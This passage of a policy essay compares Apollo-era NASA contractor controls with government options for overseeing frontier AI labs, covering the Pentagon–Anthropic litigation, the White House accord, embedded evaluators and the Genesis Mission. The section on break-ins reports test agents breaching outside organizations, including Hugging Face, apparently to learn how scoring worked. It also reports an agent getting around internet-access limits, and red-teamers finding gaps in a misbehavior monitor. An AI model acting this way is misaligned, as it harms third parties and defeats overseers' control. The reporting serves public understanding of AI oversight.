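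Others want much more public ownership. Thierer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of each large AI company. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to own them outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that people outside the labs cannot tell whether those inside are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the owners to get nothing. He had since learned that France paid huge sums for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s.

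Ackerman is right that outsiders know too little about the labs, but some of his evidence against the companies is weaker. Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. Ackerman says this means Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to harm up to that many people, but the threshold only determines when regulators can block a release and does not permit harm below it.

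The government could also get much of the missing information by requiring inspections, without owning the labs. If it took them over, it would still need people who could judge the work, and it would depend on researchers who might not want to work for it.

Taking the companies without payment would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Ackerman believes the Defense Production Act of 1950 "can be the lever of victory." The act lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fulfill them before other orders. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it might also let the government claim so much computing power that no lab could train a frontier model outside a national project. The labs' owners would then keep their shares but lose control of their most important work. She adds that experts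 dispute whether the government could use the act this way in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

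## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel a lab

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the frontier lab Anthropic. (The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court papers use that name.) Anthropic was willing to sell the department its AI model, Claude, but would not drop two limits on how it could be used. Instead of compelling the company, Hegseth announced on February 27 that he was shutting it out of defense work as a risk to national security.

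The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of these events. Judge Rita Lin wrote it in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. She ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

### The 2025 agreements

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the department's chief digital and AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that June and July, bringing the combined maximum to $800 million. These contracts were small by Apollo's standards. NASA's contract with General Electric alone grew to more than three times Anthropic's ceiling,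 before adjusting for inflation.

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to refuse some tasks, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, whose safeguards could record a risk score but not block anything or report to Anthropic. Its usage policy was also looser, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

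The policy set these two limits, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into every department contract for AI services.

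Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

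The department could have tested the argument about weapons, which is technical. The argument about surveillance is partly about what the law should forbid, and officials have a better case for saying that Congress should decide that.

Officials objected most to the idea of a supplier making policy during military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the limits otherwise had no exceptions. But a commander has little time to wait for a company's answer in the middle of an attack.

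Then an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no evidence showing what the executive's concern was or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Still, officials could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object next time.

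Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a tool the military depends on.

Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That offer counts against Hegseth's later charge that the company wanted "veto power", because the department could end any veto by switching suppliers. But switching would take time, and when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Defense Department and others six months.

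### From ultimatum to exclusion

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without the limits.

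Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." In eight days, the department had threatened to compel Anthropic, excluded it and resumed negotiations. The talks failed, and on March 5 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

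Other parts of the government still wanted the company's technology. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work. Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The cases shared most of their facts but had different outcomes.

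| | Judge Lin, California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
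| Lack of advance notice | Harmed Anthropic | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation void, with a permanent injunction | Designation stands |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the law's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", but he thought the law covered what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motives.

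Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

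By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. Lin found that the company could not change or shut down a model it had delivered, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The majority worried instead about training before delivery. Katsas wrote that a defense system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could train its contract limits into Claude.

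There is little evidence that this had happened. The government's main example was a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, the department's tests could not cover every situation. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models. If opacity alone justified exclusion, the department would have to exclude every frontier lab.

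On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, yet the department gave it the July 2025 agreement and acted only after Amodei refused the new term. Lin relied on officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo justifying the designation complained of its hostility in the press.

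The timing supports the majority's account of why the relationship ended. Lin's evidence is more relevant to why the government went further than canceling a contract. On that question, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority answered that Hegseth could reasonably choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case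 Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

There was no sign of a settlement that week. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. His explanation conflicts with Lin's finding that only two limits remained in dispute, and with RedState's claim that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

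### What a contract can require

The government has three main legal tools for getting what it wants from a lab: ordinary contract terms, orders under the Defense Production Act, and seizure with compensation.

Under a contract, the government can require whatever the company has agreed to. Federal contracts commonly let officials order changes within the general scope of the work, usually with a price adjustment, and end the contract when that suits the government. NASA's boards and inspectors used powers like these. But such powers apply only after a company has signed, so the Defense Department could hold a lab to "all lawful uses" only if the lab had accepted that term. If the lab had not, the department could stop buying from it.

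The supply chain designation goes further than canceling a contract because it also affects what other companies may buy. Its scope has been unclear from the start. Hegseth's announcement banned contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but Justice Department lawyers later told the California court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The lawyers said this included using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

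Those statements concerned the designation that Lin struck down. The surviving one bars contractors from using Anthropic's products on contracts the ban covers. National Law Review notes that this may or may not include, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may stop using the company's products entirely. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By that estimate, the designation threatened more of the company's revenue than the $200 million agreement had offered.

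National Law Review also warns that the government could now designate an ordinary software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. This may be too pessimistic, because the secretary must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, even though Lin found nothing in the record about which lesser measures he had considered.

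### What the Defense Production Act can require

The act gives the president two powers that matter most here. He can put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, but he can make a company accept an order only if he finds the company capable of filling it. He can also direct where materials (such as scarce computer chips), services and facilities go, and on what conditions.

The act also lets the government collect information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to make developers report on the training and safety tests of their largest models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reports like these would give officials some of the information NASA got from its resident managers, but not the right to approve designs.

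The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse an order in some circumstances, including when the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or when the order is for something the supplier does not supply. How much the government could get from Anthropic would therefore depend on exactly what it ordered.

| Order | Argument that the act allows it | Argument that it does not |
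|---|---|---|
| Sell the existing model on existing terms, ahead of other customers | This is the act's normal use | Very little, if the company has the capacity |
| Sell the existing model without the two limits | The company already supplies the product, and only the contract would change | The limits are part of the company's regular terms |
| Retrain the model, or build a new one that refuses less | The company is capable of doing it | The company does not supply such a product, and the order may violate its free speech |

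Hegseth seems to have threatened the second kind of order, since he talked about making Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic could have answered that its policy for the department had always included both limits. The government could have replied that the company had already loosened its policy for this customer, so the terms were negotiable. The government also writes the rules and could amend them. Neither argument is clearly stronger, and no court ruled on them because Hegseth never issued the order.

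Even with the limits removed from the contract, Claude's training might have made it refuse a task. The department would then have needed the third kind of order, which is the most doubtful. Supporters of such an order could point to March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so the order did not show what happens when a company refuses.

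A closer comparison is the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. The FBI got a court order under a different law that required Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that forcing it to write code would burden it unreasonably and violate its right to free speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on these objections. A lab that trains its model to follow a set of written values would have at least as good a free speech argument as Apple did, though a court might treat the training as ordinary product design.

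Even a valid order might not produce a good model. The act's criminal penalties of up to $10,000 or a year in prison are mild for a company of this size, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order. The order would bind the company, but its researchers could resign. An official can count ventilators, but he would need considerable expertise to tell whether a reluctant team had retrained a model as well as it could.

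Lin thought the threat to use the act undermined the designation, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two are less contradictory than she suggests, since a military that depends heavily on one supplier has the most reason to worry that the supplier will fail it. But Hegseth proposed to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which makes little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it.

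### Taking a lab and paying for it

The government could also take all or part of the lab itself, but the president would almost certainly need authorization from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without legislation. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition some kinds of property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

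Congress would also have to fund the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. Courts normally set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. According to National Law Review, the appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion. At that valuation, compensation for Anthropic alone would be about nine times the 2008 estimate of Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost.

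The price of seizing Anthropic would also depend on the valuation date. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and a CNBC interviewer put the company's worth at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. The shares closed that day at $97.17 and traded at about $87.63 the next morning, a fall of 10 percent. If the company was worth almost $2 trillion at the close, that fall cut the price of seizing it by nearly $200 billion. Officials could also push the price down by attacking the company first. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself, but they might struggle to separate these from the effects of a long public dispute.

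Taking control for a limited time would be cheaper, but the government would still have to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government had to compensate the Pewee Coal Company for its losses while the government ran its mine during the Second World War.

The government might instead take a copy of a model's weights and leave the company in business. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, and secret weights would probably qualify. Compensation would be hard to set, because nobody sells the weights of a leading model outright, and their value depends on competitors not having them. The government would also get only that model, not the people who know how to build the next one.

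Anthropic's high valuation, which makes seizure expensive, also weakened its case against exclusion. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In September the court doubted that the designation had done much damage to the company's reputation, because its valuation had risen so much. A less valuable lab might have shown greater harm, but it would also have found it harder to refuse the department.

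### Bargaining with a supplier that has other customers

Aircraft companies such as Martin, which sold almost entirely to the military in the 1950s, were in a much weaker position than Anthropic. Anthropic gave up an agreement worth at most $100 million a year and then sold shares to the public at a far higher valuation. If a lab doesn't need the government's money, officials who want its product have to bargain with the lab, exclude it in the hope of changing its mind, or compel it.

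Excluding Anthropic was practical because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. NASA had no such alternative to North American in 1967. The exclusion may also have discouraged other labs from refusing similar terms, and it evidently worried some employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

But excluding Anthropic did not get the department Claude on the department's terms. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that the other models were not yet a full substitute. In a national AGI program, the government might depend on one lab that was well ahead of the rest. If that lab refused the government's terms, excluding it would mean giving up the best model. To keep the model, the government would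 have to bargain or use powers of compulsion that no court has tested on an AI lab.

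## The White House accord and the Genesis Mission

Between April and July 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into other organizations' computers, which neither company had intended. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example by running programs and opening websites.) The break-ins helped bring the government and the labs to an agreement that relied on promises instead of contracts or orders.

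### The break-ins and the pauses

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not determine until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

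On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, which cites the New York Times.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved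 tools. (The Press Trust of India gives that incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press points to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.)

OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. After Apollo 6, by contrast, NASA rather than the companies that had built the Saturn V decided when the rocket could fly again.

### What the six companies promised

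In June President Trump had already ordered a system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release if the companies agreed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early August officials met the leading labs to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

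On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's now-preferred name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

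Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". On December 3 the companies and the White House added dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
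| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, which is an odd order. The companies must also monitor "critical areas" that nobody had fully defined by early December, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on Semafor's reporting. NASA wrote a specification first and then sent people to check the hardware against it. Without a standard, an auditor can look for weaknesses but can't determine whether a company has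 passed.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, called this a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the accord names no auditors and sets no standards for what they must test. California passed laws in the fall to create a process for validating AI auditors, which may partly answer her question.

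### Legal force

The accord has almost no direct legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, no government certification and no agency to supervise the companies. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will make its steps compulsory "over time". Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

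The voluntary accord might still affect a lawsuit. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a lab's model caused damage and the lab had no outside auditor, the victim's lawyers could ask why the lab had not done what its competitors had promised to do. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead their customers, might also take an interest in a lab that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. Both routes are slow and begin after something has gone wrong.

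The signers also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, which creates a separate legal risk. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Apollo's contractors had less reason to worry about this. NASA imposed common requirements through each company's contract, so Boeing and Douglas did not have to agree with each other on how carefully to test a rocket stage.

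### Who oversees the accord

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Hegseth is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force agreed on safety deadlines with Anthropic thirteen days after Michael had again called the company a supply chain risk.

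Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but so far his task force can mainly make recommendations. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline. According to Hindustan Times, the task force is also charged with considering whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

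The task force has some informal influence. Clayton said that after the visa applications came to light, officials told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems and to prevent it from happening again. He didn't say what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. Most large companies would probably have helped anyway, so the episode is weak evidence of how a lab would respond to an instruction that would seriously set back its work, such as ending a training run.

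No public report on compliance with the accord appears to have come out by early December, when none of the deadlines had passed. The White House statement of December 3 provides for a board committee at each company to review compliance, but does not commit the companies to publishing the results.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published before the accord, Amodei had gone further by committing Anthropic to host embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its models and records. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too.

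The case for letting evaluators into labs is that outsiders have usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warning signs, which an outsider cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator and so stands to gain if labs accept the argument, but the timing of the attack still supports the argument.

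Anthropic has published the most detail about what an evaluator may see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models' neural networks.

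Anthropic is planning three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

An evaluator at the second or third level can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. These terms are better than the ones the labs first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

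The consulting firm Accenture is also evaluating Anthropic's models, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025 and sells services built on Claude. This work is a small part of Accenture's business, however.

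OpenAI has given outsiders access for at least one project. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its own agents. They found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", which suggests that OpenAI's staff had not looked hard enough or that people who build a system are bad at seeing its gaps. NASA had the second problem when it missed the danger of the oxygen in the Apollo 1 cabin.

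An embedded evaluator somewhat resembles the resident manager NASA kept at a contractor's plant. Both work on site and can learn things the company would not put in a report. But the resident manager worked for the customer, who could withhold payment or reject the hardware, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to stop a training run. It can embarrass the company by publishing, which could be a strong sanction for a lab that sells itself on safety. As experts pointed out to Reuters, though, the labs choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited to other labs has some reason to soften its criticism.

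METR has one advantage over NASA's residents because it can tell the public what it finds. The Phillips review stayed hidden from Congress for more than a year because both NASA and the company wanted to keep it private.

### The Genesis Mission

The accord concerns how labs control their models and involves no purchase. The Genesis Mission is a government program that gives the companies work. Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

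The main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the department's supercomputers, its large collections of scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and laboratories where robots run experiments. A researcher looking for a better magnet, for example, might have a model propose thousands of alloys, test the best ones in simulation, and send a few to an automated laboratory. The measurements would then go back into the model. The AI labs' general-purpose models are among the mission's tools, but the mission is not a program to build AGI.

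The government chooses which scientific problems to work on, but each AI company still decides how to design and train its own general-purpose models. The order told the energy secretary to list at least twenty scientific challenges within 60 days, in fields such as fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was to review the list and coordinate the other agencies.

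On December 18, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright met representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, calls this the first official meeting on the order. All 24 companies signed on to work with the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, according to Briefly's short summary, *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission*. General Electric's competitors had resisted its work on Apollo because General Electric would have supervised them. No company supervises another in the Genesis Mission, which may be why so many competitors joined.

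They signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent that normally commit nobody to pay or deliver anything. Binding terms come later, in agreements for particular projects. The executive order provided no money and made its instructions depend on Congress appropriating funds. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, less than the value of NASA's Apollo contract with General Electric alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

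Companies may also pay part of the cost. Reuters reported in October 2025 that under a supercomputer deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing time. This nearly reverses Apollo's arrangement, in which NASA paid for the contractors' work and often for their plants and equipment. A company that invests its own money has a stronger position in disagreements with the government over how to use the machines.

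Reports that companies have committed $2.4 billion in computing to the mission remain unconfirmed, and the executive order contains no such figure. The total would also overstate the companies' expense if they valued donated computing time at the price they charge customers rather than at what it costs them to provide.

### Shares in the labs

Some politicians would rather have the government own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most ambitious proposal, which is for the public to own half of each large AI company. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in other companies, but the accord Trump signed in September gave the government no shares.

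A good argument for public ownership, unrelated to safety, is that it would give everyone part of the profits if AI makes a few companies enormously rich while other people lose their jobs. Taxes could do much the same, but a government that owns shares does not have to keep finding profits that companies have moved abroad.

Ownership is less promising as a way to control the labs, because half the shares need not carry half the votes. In one version of Nick Bostrom's model, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each. Suppose the founders hold 1 percent of all shares and the government holds 50 percent as ordinary stock, with one vote per share. For every 100 shares, the founders then have 1,000 votes, the government 50 and everyone else 49. The government would own half the company but have less than 5 percent of the votes. Congress could demand shares with more votes, but the founders would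 oppose that demand far more strongly than a claim on profits.

Even if the government got its votes and appointed half the directors, those directors would still learn about the models from the company's managers. When the administration used its golden share to keep a steel plant open, it needed no special knowledge, because anyone can see whether a plant is open. Judging whether a model is safe enough for the next stage of training is much harder. NASA owned no part of Douglas, but Marshall made the company reorganize its Sacramento test site because Marshall's people knew enough to see what was wrong with it.

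An owner can hire experts too, and holding half of a company's shares should at least get them access to the company. The more serious problem is that the owner profits when the company does. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading. If a safety pause cut that value by 10 percent, a government with half the shares would lose about $100 billion on paper. Officials who had promised that money to voters might be reluctant to order the pause.

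### Compared with a NASA contract

A NASA contract combined a specification, payment, an inspector and the right to refuse delivery. Each of the newer arrangements has some of these, usually in a weaker form.

| Arrangement | Specification | Payment by the government | Inspector | Right to refuse delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA contract for a rocket stage | Detailed, and frozen at each baseline | Costs and a profit | NASA staff at the plant | Yes |
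| White House accord | Four general promises, with standards still to come | None | An auditor the company chooses | No |
| Embedded evaluators | None | None | METR and others, by invitation | No |
| Genesis Mission | Scientific challenges, but not the design of the labs' models | Some, with companies sharing the cost | The department, for its own projects | Depends on each project's agreement |
| Public shares | None | The price of the shares, if it pays | Directors, if the shares carry votes | No, but a controlling owner could halt a release |

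The Genesis Mission is the closest to Apollo, because the government chooses the problems and pays for part of the work. But the mission mostly uses the labs' models. A Saturn V stage that NASA rejected had no other buyer, whereas if the Energy Department tried a model on fusion research and found it unreliable, it could switch to another company's, and the first company would still sell its model to everyone else.

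Money explains much of the difference. NASA could demand drawings, inspections and signatures because it was paying for the hardware, whereas the six signers of the accord receive nothing for their promises. A government that wanted stronger rights could pay for them, though a lab with plenty of private customers would want a high price. It could also make those rights a legal condition of doing the work at all, as the FRONTIER Act's supporters want for some of the accord's promises.

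Even a right to refuse delivery would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before there was anything to deliver. NASA could prevent a lot of damage by inspecting a rocket stage before it left the factory, since a defective stage generally did its damage later, on a test stand or a launch pad.

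## Which of NASA's controls would carry over to AI labs

NASA had other controls over its contractors besides the right to refuse delivery, and each control worked because some condition held in Apollo. The conditions in this table come from the historical record. The last column is inference, since no government has yet tried to direct a frontier lab this way.

| Control | Condition in Apollo | Whether a frontier lab meets it |
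|---|---|---|
| Buying power | The companies made most of their sales to the government | No, unless the government spends vastly more |
| Specification | NASA could describe the product in advance and divide it among companies | For the equipment around a model, but not for its abilities or goals |
| Change control | Engineers could usually trace what a change would affect | A lab can record every change but often can't predict the effect |
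| Testing | A failed test did its damage at the test site, and hardware behaved no better because someone was watching | No |
| Formal reviews | Reviewers judged an existing design or vehicle | Yes before release, but only partly before training |
| In-house competence | NASA had thousands of engineers | Not at present |
| Neutral integrator | The integrator did not compete with the builders and could give them orders | Possible, but nobody has the job |

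### Buying power

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That sum would have been noticeable to the company at the time, when its revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). By October 31, 2026, its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so it was taking in $100 million about every eleven hours.

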